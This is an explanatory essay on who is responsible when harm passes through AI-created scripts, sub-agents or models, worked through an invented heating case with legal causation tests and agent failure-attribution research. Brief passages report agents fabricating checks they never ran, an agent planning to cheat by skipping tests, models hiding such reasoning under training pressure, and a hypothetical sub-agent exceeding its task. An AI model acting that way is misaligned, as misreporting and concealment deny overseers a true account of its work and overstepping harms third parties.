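# Attributing responsibility for harms that pass through AI-created tools, code and agents

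## The problem and the case used throughout

An AI-created intermediary is a tool, piece of code, stored instruction, agent or model that an AI system made and through which harm later occurs. The AI system that made it is the upstream agent. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works on a task over many steps and can take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Some of these actions leave behind a working object that may do harm long after the agent has finished and the person who set the task has stopped paying attention.

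When harm passes through something an AI created, someone has to find out what happened and whether the upstream agent's act caused the harm or merely came before it. The upstream agent may bear less responsibility, or none, if the intermediary made choices of its own or a person altered it. A court may have to decide who pays, the victims may want to know whom to blame, and the company that trained the model has to decide what to change in training. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have each worked on parts of this problem, and they do not all mean the same thing by "responsible".

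Mukherjee and Chang (2026) give a legal example in *Operational Agency*. A user makes a lawful request to an agent, "CreatorBot", for a report on market trends. To gather material, CreatorBot designs and launches subordinate agents, the "ScraperBots", which copy copyrighted work on a large scale. The user never asked for any copying, and nobody can sue the ScraperBots that did it.

### Four kinds of intermediary

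Intermediaries differ in how much they decide for themselves. This matters because the upstream agent did not make the intermediary's choices, or at least did not make them in full.

Fixed code involves the least decision-making, because a script turns each input into an output by rule, without assessing whether the rule still suits the circumstances. Its behaviour may vary a good deal with the inputs, but the agent fixed the whole range of that behaviour when it wrote the script. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports an everyday example from a talk by Clement Pang, who spent six months building an open-source system for running many agents at once. An agent that has to wait for something writes a small monitoring program and goes to sleep. The program keeps running and wakes the agent only when a signal arrives.

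A stored instruction or memory is text that an AI system saves and a later run of some model reads. It takes effect only through that later run, which has to interpret it in a new setting and may apply, misread or overlook it. Pang's advice includes giving agents a written specification that they can search and edit as they work. He also described long-running agents that "retire" by passing on what they know to a fresh agent and then signing off. If the handover contains a mistake, the agent that made it is no longer at work when the mistake takes effect.

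A sub-agent, which is an AI agent that another AI agent started and instructed, has more latitude because it receives a goal and works out the steps. How much the upstream agent controls depends on the surrounding software. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found five that can start sub-agents, by different mechanisms. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the language model decides when to start a sub-agent, what task to give it and when to collect the results, up to a maximum depth of delegation. In OpenCode, the model chooses from a list of specialists, and the software fixes in advance what each one may do. So human programmers determine much of what an OpenCode sub-agent can do, even though an AI system starts it.

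In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, observes that agents cooperate efficiently as long as they can treat other agents as tools with defined inputs and outputs. But a sub-agent is not much like a tool if it can respond to its input in ways the upstream agent did not foresee.

The last kind is a model trained on the AI system's output. The upstream agent influences the model through data or the design of the training, and no one can point to a line of code or an instruction in the resulting model as the source of a given act. AI agents already train models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a benchmark that gives an agent $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. In 28% of runs, the agents added newly trained parts to existing models or trained a new model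 from scratch. An AI system might instead supply only the examples and leave the rest to a human engineer.

The ordering is rough. A trained model that sorts e-mail into two folders decides far less than a sub-agent with a company credit card. The kinds also mix, since an agent may write a script that starts more agents.

### Why such chains are now ordinary

A few years ago, a human programmer who wanted several AI agents to work together had to specify their number and roles in advance. In three commercial coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, the main agent now decides during the run whether, when and how to start others. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each of the three on 354 programming tasks, once with this feature on and once with it off. With it on, the main agent created an average of 6.69 sub-agents per easy task and 15.84 per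 hard task. On the hard tasks of LoopsBench, a benchmark of sustained software development, Claude Code averaged about 134 sub-agents per task.

One of their runs shows how a decision by the upstream agent can spoil work it handed to others. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. At 17.5 minutes it gave 22 of the program's commands to 20 sub-agents, which all started within 11 seconds, and waited for all of them to return. It had assumed they had a two-hour limit. Two reported back, and the deadline cut off the other 18. Five of those 18 had already written files into the shared workspace but had not reported that they were finished. The resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests.

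Li and colleagues also had annotators read all 1,062 runs that used the feature, and they recorded 804 instances of failed coordination. In 23 of these, under 3%, the main agent's brief left out something the sub-agent needed to know. This failure is not typical, but it is the closest to the heating case below. The researchers switched the feature on themselves, so their counts describe what happens once it is on rather than how often people use it.

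Other evidence suggests that use is wide. According to Mukherjee and Chang, by 2026 the leading providers' standard developer tools could start sub-agents automatically. Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a single human task spread over thousands of sub-agents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. That is far more sub-agents than the averages Li and colleagues report, but the same difficulty can arise with fewer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly argues that in any long chain, it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect the user to audit a sub-agent several steps away.

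### The heating case

The following case is invented, and the facts are deliberately simple.

A property firm asks an AI agent to cut heating costs in a block of flats. The agent writes a control script, a short program that sends settings to the building's heating controller. The script sets no minimum temperature. The agent also starts a sub-agent to adjust the script. Weeks later, on a freezing night, the heating drops, pipes burst, and the tenants suffer $100,000 of damage.

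The case involves the tenants and three other parties. The developer trained the AI model. The property firm put the agent to work, which makes it the deployer. The third party made the heating controller, which accepts any setting, however low. The case has three variants, which differ in what lowers the heating.

- Variant A: the script alone causes the drop. It runs just as the upstream agent wrote it.
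- Variant B: the sub-agent lowers the setting on its own initiative. Neither the firm nor the upstream agent told it to make that change.
- Variant C: a technician copies the script to a second building, and the harm happens there.

In variant A, only fixed code comes between the upstream agent and the burst pipes. Variant B adds a decision by a second AI agent. Variant C instead adds a decision by a person, who chooses to use the script in a building outside the upstream agent's task.

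The missing minimum temperature is an ordinary omission. Anthropic gives the example of the request "buy me new shoes", which has limits on size and budget that no sensible person would need to be told, and warns that an AI agent may follow such a request literally at the expense of everything else its user cares about. Similarly, a request to cut heating costs assumes that the building will stay warm enough to keep water from freezing in the pipes. Whether the missing limit caused the damage and whether somebody should have supplied it are separate questions, but the word "responsible" covers both.

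### Four senses of responsibility

Calling someone responsible for the burst pipes may mean that their conduct helped cause the damage (causal responsibility), that they deserve blame for it (moral responsibility), or that a court can make them pay for it (legal responsibility). It may also mean that they must now make sure it does not happen again.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish similar senses of responsibility in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal responsibility, legal liability, moral responsibility and role-responsibility, which covers the tasks and duties that go with a position. The duty to prevent a repeat belongs under role-responsibility. It is forward-looking in the terms of *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023), because it concerns a state of affairs that an agent is supposed to bring about, whereas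 blame and compensation concern one that already exists and are backward-looking.

Someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples of people who cause an outcome without being to blame for it: a young child who lacks the capacities that blame presupposes, and an adult who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch that showed no sign of being dangerous. Legal liability can also exist without moral fault, as *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) points out. Under vicarious liability, an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong despite having done nothing wrong itself. An engineer who joins a firm the day after an accident may be responsible for preventing the next one despite having had no part in the first.

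Some philosophers have tried to reduce moral responsibility to the forward-looking question. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking where punishment or reward would be effective. The standard objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through R. Jay Wallace, is that this view loses track of who actually did wrong and, in exceptional cases, could justify treating someone known to be innocent as blameworthy. The objection has some force for AI systems. A developer may find it easy to retrain a model after an accident, and machine-learning engineers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which earlier decisions the training should reinforce or discourage. But being the easiest thing to change is no evidence that the model was at fault, still less that the people around it were not.

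### What made the difference, and who should have acted otherwise

Accounts of responsibility are broadly either causal or normative. Causal accounts identify what made the difference, based on whether the outcome would change if some earlier act or event were different. Normative accounts identify who should have acted otherwise, so they need a standard of conduct from law, morality or the rules of a trade.

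Either answer can be yes when the other is no. The frost made a difference to the pipes, but nobody thinks the frost should have acted otherwise. An inspector who skips an inspection should have acted otherwise even if the inspection would have turned up nothing, in which case skipping it made no difference.

Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. An actor meets this condition by being a cause of the harm, even if not the only or most important one. This avoids having to rank causes, but it will seldom rule out many actors, so the choice among them has to rest mostly on standards of conduct. Vicarious liability also fits the condition awkwardly, since the employer who pays may have contributed nothing beyond hiring the employee. In legal doctrine, lawyers look first for a factual cause, roughly conduct without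 which the harm would not have happened, and then for a proximate cause, a requirement that limits which factual causes lead to liability.

Normative accounts have their own difficulty with AI agents. People have much less settled expectations about what an AI agent should do when asked to save money on heating than about what a competent heating engineer does in January. It is also unclear whether "should" applies to the agent in the way it applies to the engineer. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. That premise is contestable, but other philosophers reach the same conclusion on the ground that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding.

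### An AI system is not now a legal person

The legal position is clearer. A legal person is an entity that can hold rights and bear duties, and so can sue and be sued. Human beings and companies are legal persons, but according to Porter and colleagues, AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to how the law treats animals. A dog is legally property, so someone bitten by a dog sues its owner.

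Recent developments have mostly confirmed this. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on who is liable under English private law when AI causes harm. According to the law firm Freshfields, it starts from the position that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on others. Four US states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have gone further and banned AI personhood by statute, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Tennessee's law, which dates from April 2026, excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

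The legal scholar Lawrence Solum told the radio station KMUW (2026) that the law could recognise AI systems as limited-purpose persons, able to sue, be sued and own shares, and that this "could happen tomorrow if someone wanted it to". He would not extend criminal liability to today's models because he thinks they lack the capacities of a moral being. The commentary in AI Frontiers opposes the state bans on AI personhood because personhood might one day help. When an agent acts independently, it can be hard to prove that any particular human was at fault, and an agent with its own goals and assets might respond to penalties. The commentary also accepts that personhood could weaken human accountability, and that today's language models probably should not have it.

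Commentators disagree about how much the present rule disadvantages victims. Mukherjee and Chang see a structural void, in which the bots cannot be defendants and the AI's autonomy shields the humans. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's conclusion that English law can largely cope without a special regime. The two positions address somewhat different questions. The Taskforce's statement concerns non-deliberate harms in English private law, while the CreatorBot example depends on American copyright doctrine, which requires a volitional act of copying.

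In the heating case, the rule means that the tenants cannot sue the agent that wrote the script or the sub-agent that adjusted it. They can sue the developer, the property firm or the maker of the controller, and in variant C the technician or the technician's employer. The rule does not determine whether any of those claims would succeed.

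## Reconstructing what happened

Whether the tenants in the heating case can recover anything depends on facts they cannot see. Their pipes burst in both variants A and B, but in one the script ran as written and in the other a sub-agent changed a setting. An investigator has to establish who or what made the intermediary, on whose instruction, what passed at each handoff, what changed afterwards, and who could have stopped it. A handoff is any point where one party passes work to another, such as when the upstream agent gives the sub-agent its task.

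To reconstruct an incident, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The causes may lie in how a company built the system, in the circumstances of its use, or in how the agent handled the task. Variant B may well involve all three, since the firm's request did not mention frost, the controller accepted any setting, and the sub-agent chose a dangerous one.

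### A handoff record for variant B

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging every call from one agent to another, with the caller, recipient, task, permissions, time and outcome, and a link to the task that prompted the call. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) adds whether anyone checked the result and, if so, whether it was the agent itself, another agent, a tool or a person. The table below combines these fields with a few needed for the heating case, using invented entries.

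| Field | Entry in variant B | Later question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Originating task | The property firm's request to cut heating costs | For whom was the sub-agent working? |
| Sender | Upstream agent, with its model version, developer and deployer | Which companies might be liable? |
| Recipient | Sub-agent, with the same details | Whose behaviour might training need to change? |
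| Instruction, word for word | "Adjust the script to reduce costs" | Did the sub-agent go beyond its task? |
| Information supplied | The script and past heating bills, but no weather forecast | Could the sub-agent have foreseen the damage? |
| Permissions | May send any setting without approval | Who could have limited or stopped it? |
| Change made | Time, old setting, new setting, and the script before and after | Would the pipes have burst without the change? |
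| Checks | None | Who, if anyone, failed to do their part? |

The software can fill in the first six fields when the upstream agent starts the sub-agent. The last two come weeks later, so a log that covered only the handoff would miss the act that lowered the heating. In variant A the "change made" field would be empty, which would be good evidence that the script alone caused the drop, but only if the investigator had reason to think the log was complete.

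### How well failures can be traced today

Computer scientists use "failure attribution" to mean the search for the agent and step that caused a run to fail. The first benchmark for it, Who&When, appeared in 2025. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as a set of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents on question-answering tasks. Fifty-eight come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The other 126 come from CaptainAgent, in which a manager agent assembles a new team for each task. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in every run.

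Early results were poor. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases and the right step in about 13%. In late 2025, *AgenTracer* showed that a small model trained for the task could beat much larger general ones. The best recent figures come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which maps which earlier outputs each step used, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. On Who&When, it named the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%.

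Deng and colleagues also tested the method on 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failures. It named the exact step in 80.3% of runs, and the right agent in 85.4% of the runs that involved several agents. Most of this improvement seems to come from the benchmark being easier. With the same underlying model, reading the whole log at once found the step in 17.9% of *Who&When* runs and 69.7% of the *Pro* runs. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects an error, so the location of the fault is known. Real accidents are less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues found a second, causally independent fault in 34 of the 95 failed runs they examined. The 52.7% is probably the better guide to the heating case, and at that rate the best method still picks the wrong step almost half the time.

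Naming the step is harder than naming the agent, partly because a run has few agents and many steps. A guess that picks the wrong step may still pick the right agent. Errors also tend to come well before their visible effects. In one Who&When run that Deng and colleagues analyse, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in the table at step 16, but the mistake only became visible at step 19, when the system gave the answer as five films instead of six. In the Who&When runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median distance from error to symptom was about two-thirds of the run.

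Omissions can also be hard to locate. *VERSE* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted known faults in successful runs and asked an AI supervisor to find them. When the fault was the agent finishing too early, the supervisor identified the message just after the fault in all 169 cases. In the heating case, an investigator looking for the first visibly wrong act may likewise overlook the missing minimum temperature and identify the sub-agent's change instead.

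### What makes an error "decisive"

Deng and colleagues follow Who&When in defining the decisive error as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The definition assumes that a correct alternative exists at that step, that the rest of the run would then have gone well, and that one step deserves the label. The test is counterfactual, but people and models mostly apply it by reading the log, without rerunning anything.

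Experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists annotated 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one of them flagged, 16.2% were flagged by all three and 56.1% by only one. Specialists may see different mistakes because they expect different approaches. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts it starting with code. The paper concludes that language models have scored badly at finding these steps partly because the benchmarks accept only one answer. This seems right, although some of the disagreement may be human error.

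Rerunning the agent is a more objective way to find where a run went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs, an average of 331 times per run, and recorded how often it went on to succeed. Four language models had separately marked the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The models identified the step where it fell most in only 7 of their 188 answers. A human annotator labelled a smaller set, and the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested.

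The same measurements give each step a share of the failure:

share of a step = (chance of success before it − chance after it) ÷ chance at the start

Suppose an agent starts with a 0.8 chance of success and one step cuts that chance from 0.7 to 0.2. That step's share is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. Over a failed run, the shares add up to 100%, and a step that raises the chance of success has a negative share.

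These shares measure each step against what the same agent usually does from that point. If the upstream agent nearly always forgets to set a minimum temperature, its chance of success is already low before it writes any code, so the omission barely lowers it further. The method therefore finds an agent's occasional mistakes but often misses its habitual ones. It also needs a task that researchers can repeat hundreds of times, which in the heating case would mean simulating the building and the weather.

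Chen and colleagues define the decisive step differently, as the point at which failure becomes inevitable, and they take each agent's role into account. If one agent invents a fact and another has the job of checking facts, the decisive step is the checker's failure to catch it. So in variant B, if the upstream agent was supposed to review the sub-agent's changes, the decisive step would be the missed review. This definition may be sensible for debugging, but it includes a judgment about who should have acted otherwise in a label that looks causal. An investigator who uses the label has already answered part of the normative question.

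### Handoff logs and verifiable identity

Most fields in the table depend on somebody having logged the handoff. In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan writes that exchanges between agents are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct. In her example, company X's agent hands work to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, although no human chose that combination. She wants regulators to require a record of each handoff showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it.

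Srinivasan also argues that even perfect logs are not enough unless each agent has a verifiable identity, because otherwise nobody could connect a harmful act to the company behind the agent. The US standards agency NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026, and the OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording what agents do. But according to *HDP* (2026), only one of the thirty deployed agent systems surveyed by the 2025 AI Agent Index cryptographically signed its requests. A cryptographic signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check.

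*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a signed record proves only that the signer committed to its accuracy, not that the recorded action happened. *Notarized Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that the service on the receiving end sign a receipt for each action. In variant B, the heating controller would sign a receipt for every setting it accepted. The tenants could then show which agent sent the low setting even if that agent's own log were lost, though the receipt would not explain why the agent sent it.

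### Promises made and accepted

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to interpret such a record. He treats every independent component, human or artificial, as making promises about its own behaviour and accepting or declining what others offer. No component can make a promise for another, so whoever receives an offer or a request is responsible for accepting it, which Burgess calls the Downstream Principle.

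Burgess applies this to an AI agent one exchange at a time. The agent, by which he means the program wrapped around a language model, accepts the user's request and passes it to the model. The model accepts the prompt and recommends an action. Even if the recommendation is inappropriate, the agent chooses whether to carry it out. Each tool is responsible for the access it allows, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. In variant B, the sub-agent accepted a vague task, the controller accepted a dangerous setting, and the property firm is responsible for both agents as their owner.

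The Downstream Principle is useful for reconstruction because it directs attention to what each recipient could have refused. It is less convincing as an account of responsibility. A recipient can decline only what it can recognise as a problem, and much "acceptance" is automatic. A program that carries out whatever the model recommends does not choose in any ordinary sense. The principle also tends to move responsibility from the developer, whose model made the recommendation, to the deployer. Burgess says that the agent must clean up any mess involving third parties, but the tenants accepted nothing from any of these agents, so it is hard to see how that duty follows from the principle. He accepts that a complicated case will seldom have a single culprit, and that a chain of responsibility may have no unique end.

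### When the record is missing or wrong

Logs often leave out what an agent saw. Who&When records what each agent produced but not the full input it received, and Chen and colleagues judge that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. On their own benchmark, adding inputs and system details to the log raised step accuracy from 17% to 30%. Logs also expire. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) mentions a Google "no-logging" provision under which the company kept logs for 72 hours. The pipes in the heating case burst weeks after the agent wrote the script, and if the log has been deleted by then, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof.

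Investigators who rely on a log can also blame an agent for something no agent did. Wang and colleagues searched the Who&When logs and found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The dataset lists an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web-browsing agent, as responsible in 21 of the 25. This finding is solid because it rests on a plain text search.

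Agents' own accounts can also be unreliable. About a quarter of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined began with a fabrication, such as a lookup or check that the agent reported but never performed. An AI model annotated the failures and humans have not yet checked its annotations, so the exact share is uncertain. An agent's written reasoning can still be valuable evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that stated in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping tests. They also cite the finding that penalising such reasoning in training can lead models to hide the behaviour, so written reasoning that shows no bad motive is weak evidence that there was none.

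When several agents or people have edited the code, an investigation often has to look further back than the last editor. The benchmark ChainSWE compared coding agents that started each repair from a clean copy of the code with agents that inherited the results of earlier repairs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the success rate per bug fell from 58.9% with clean copies to 36.5% with inherited code, and that 48% of the later failures were attributable to the inherited code. Version histories help because they show who wrote each line, but they don't record an author for something everyone left out, such as the minimum temperature in the heating script.

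An investigator who wants to rerun the events to settle such doubts needs a saved copy of the whole system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. At the higher of two failure rates, 20 of the 24 restored copies behaved differently from the original run, even though repeated restorations agreed with one another perfectly. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 copies matched the original run.

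## Testing whether the AI's act caused the harm

A complete record of variant B would show that the upstream agent started the sub-agent, the sub-agent lowered the setting, and the pipes burst. But the record would not establish whether the upstream agent caused the damage, because an act can come before a harm without making a difference to it. Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, makes this the general rule in section 26.

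### The but-for test in variants A, B and C

An investigator first has to decide what to imagine in place of the act. If the upstream agent in variant A had written no script, the heating would have stayed on and the pipes would have survived. But writing a script was not wrong in itself. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, the legal scholar Wright (2001) argues that the test should focus on the wrongful part of the conduct, which here is the missing minimum temperature. A script with a minimum of 12°C would also have saved the pipes, so both comparisons give the same answer in variant A.

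In variant B the answers can differ. The upstream agent's starting a sub-agent was a but-for cause, because otherwise nobody would have lowered the setting. Leaving out the minimum was also a but-for cause if the sub-agent would have respected one. If the sub-agent would have deleted the minimum to save money, the pipes would have burst anyway, so leaving it out was not a but-for cause.

A finding on causation can decide a whole claim. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a nurse practitioner had negligently failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs, and the patient later died. The claim failed because the jury found that the negligence had not caused the death. The jury apparently believed an expert who testified that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome.

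In variant C, the technician would have had nothing to copy if the upstream agent had not written the script. Writing it was therefore a but-for cause of the damage in the second building, unless the technician would have found another script with the same flaw. Copying the script was also a but-for cause. Whether a person's free decision relieves those behind the upstream agent of responsibility is a separate question.

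The frost, the firm's request, the controller's design and the developer's training of the model probably all pass the test too. The Restatement allows for this, since it requires only that the defendant's conduct be one of the factual causes. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court values the test mainly for screening out conduct that had no effect. Wright thinks the test is unreliable for that purpose, because an act can fail it and still have contributed to the harm, though he accepts that any act that passes did contribute.

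### Two cases where the test fails

Suppose the upstream agent has started two sub-agents, one for scheduling and one for billing, and both send the controller a command to shut off the heating at the same moment. Either command alone would have burst the pipes, so neither is a but-for cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The upstream agent is still a but-for cause because it started both sub-agents. Overdetermination would matter more if the sub-agents belonged to different companies, since each company could then argue that the other's command would have caused the damage anyway.

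Suppose instead that the control script cuts the heating, but a backup script written by another agent would have cut it five minutes later. The pipes would have burst even without the control script, so it is not a but-for cause, although it plainly did the damage. This is late preemption, in which one process runs to completion and so prevents another from having its effect.

Few people would accept that a tenant who made the pipes burst a few seconds earlier by opening a window was a cause of the burst. But the tenant would count as a cause under one possible reply, which is that without the control script the pipes would have burst slightly later, and that this would have been a different event.

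### Section 27 and the NESS test

Courts dealt with overdetermination long before AI. In the classic example, two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. Section 27 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*, treats each act as a factual cause if it alone would have caused the harm at the same time. Under this rule, both shutdown commands are factual causes.

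In *Doull* the court replaced the older "substantial factor" test with this rule, but kept the older test for cases involving asbestos and other toxic substances. The court worried that under the older test a jury might find a defendant's negligence "substantial" without asking whether it had any effect. The Restatement's commentary describes cases of multiple sufficient causes as very rare, but they may become more common if upstream agents give similar instructions to many copies of the same model.

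Section 27 fits the backup script less well, because that script would have caused the harm five minutes later rather than at the same time. Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which develops an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, deals with both cases. Under this test, a condition contributed to a result if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it.

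An investigator applies the test to the scheduling sub-agent's command by listing conditions that together were enough to burst the pipes. The list might include the command, the frost, the water in the pipes, a controller that accepts any setting, and the fact that nobody turned the heating back on. It leaves out the billing sub-agent's command. Without the scheduling command, the remaining conditions are not enough, so the scheduling command contributed. Swapping the two commands shows in the same way that the billing command contributed. The colour of the boiler-room door does not count as a contributing condition, because the set would be sufficient without it.

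For the backup script, the set of conditions has to include the heating still being on when the script's command arrives. The heating was already off by then, and Wright requires every condition in the set to have existed, so the backup script did not contribute to the harm.

The NESS test also covers harms with many small contributors. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904, each of 26 mill owners discharged a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the plaintiff's property useless. Suppose six sub-agents each lower the heating by one degree, and a drop of four degrees is enough to freeze the pipes. No single change is necessary or sufficient, but each is a necessary member of some sufficient set of four, so all six contribute. Large teams of agents with narrow permissions could plausibly cause harm this way.

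The NESS test's weak point is that it does not define "sufficient", an objection raised in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). An investigator who already believes that the control script did the damage will remember to list "the heating is still on" as a condition for the backup script. Someone without that belief might leave it out and conclude that both scripts were causes. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) and *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) try to fix this by defining versions of the test within formal causal models.

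### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Their models describe a situation with variables and structural equations, which give the value of each variable in terms of others and show what would happen if somebody intervened to change one. The context consists of background factors that the model takes as given, such as the frost.

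Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ in a model M and context u if three conditions hold:

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and some other value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If X had been different, and the variables in W had stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have happened.
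- **AC3:** X is minimal. No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The symbol ⊨ means that a statement is true in the given model and context, ← means "set to", and ¬ means "not". X can be one variable or several. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 removes irrelevant details, so "the script ran and the caretaker sneezed" is not a cause.

Variant A needs only one equation, Burst = Script, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Setting Script to 0 makes Burst 0, so the script is a cause. The version with the backup script needs five variables. *Control* and *Backup* record whether each script runs, *ControlCuts* and *BackupCuts* record whether each one actually cuts the heating, and *Burst* records the damage. The equations are:

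ControlCuts = Control

BackupCuts = min(Backup, 1 − ControlCuts)

Burst = max(ControlCuts, BackupCuts)

The middle equation means that the backup script cuts the heating only if the control script has not already done so. The table shows the equations' results for the actual night and for three variations of it.

| Situation | Control | Backup | ControlCuts | BackupCuts | Burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
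| The actual night | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No control script | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No control script, BackupCuts held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No backup script | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The control script satisfies AC1, since it ran and the pipes burst. Removing it would not have saved the pipes, because the backup script would have taken over, which is why the but-for test fails. But AC2 allows the investigator to hold BackupCuts at its actual value of 0. Removing the control script would then have saved the pipes, so AC2 holds. AC3 holds because the proposed cause is a single event. The control script is therefore an actual cause.

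The backup script fails AC2. Without it, the control script would still cut the heating, and the pipes would burst no matter which other variables the investigator held at their actual values. The two scripts are not a joint cause either. Removing both would prevent the burst, but the control script satisfies AC1 and AC2 on its own, so the pair fails AC3.

Holding BackupCuts at 0 means imagining a night when the backup script runs, finds the heating on and somehow fails to cut it. Halpern justifies this by arguing that the case for blaming one process over another rests on what actually happened, and the backup script never cut anything.

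For the two simultaneous commands, the equation is Burst = max(Scheduling, Billing). Only changing both commands prevents the burst, so under the 2015 definition they are a cause together, and each is "part of a cause". The earlier versions count each command as a cause by itself, because they also let the investigator set the variables in W to values they did not actually have. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under the 2015 definition. An investigator who uses that definition should therefore not clear a sub-agent merely because its command was not a cause by itself.

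### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

If the investigator leaves out ControlCuts and BackupCuts, the equation for the two scripts becomes Burst = max(Control, Backup), the same form as the equation for the simultaneous commands. Under that equation, the backup script is part of a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, conclude that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which candidate did the damage. In a shooting with two suspects, this might be the side on which the bullet entered. In the heating case, it could be which script's command arrived while the heating was on, as shown by timed receipts from the controller.

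Adding the intermediary can also turn an act from a non-cause into a cause. Suppose the upstream agent chooses sub-agent P over sub-agent Q for a job, and either would lower the heating in the same way. In a model with variables only for the choice and the burst, the choice is not a cause, because the pipes burst either way. The choice of P becomes an actual cause if the model also has a variable for each sub-agent that records whether it lowers the heating. Q did not lower it, so AC2 allows the investigator to hold Q's variable at 0. With that variable held at 0, if the upstream agent had chosen Q, neither sub-agent would have lowered the heating and the pipes would not have burst.

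This example copies one that Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which an engineer sends a train down one of two tracks that rejoin further on. Whether flipping the switch caused the train to arrive depends on how the model represents the tracks. To address this, Halpern excludes imagined situations less normal than what actually happened. It would be abnormal for Q to receive the job and do nothing, so under this restriction the choice of P is not a cause.

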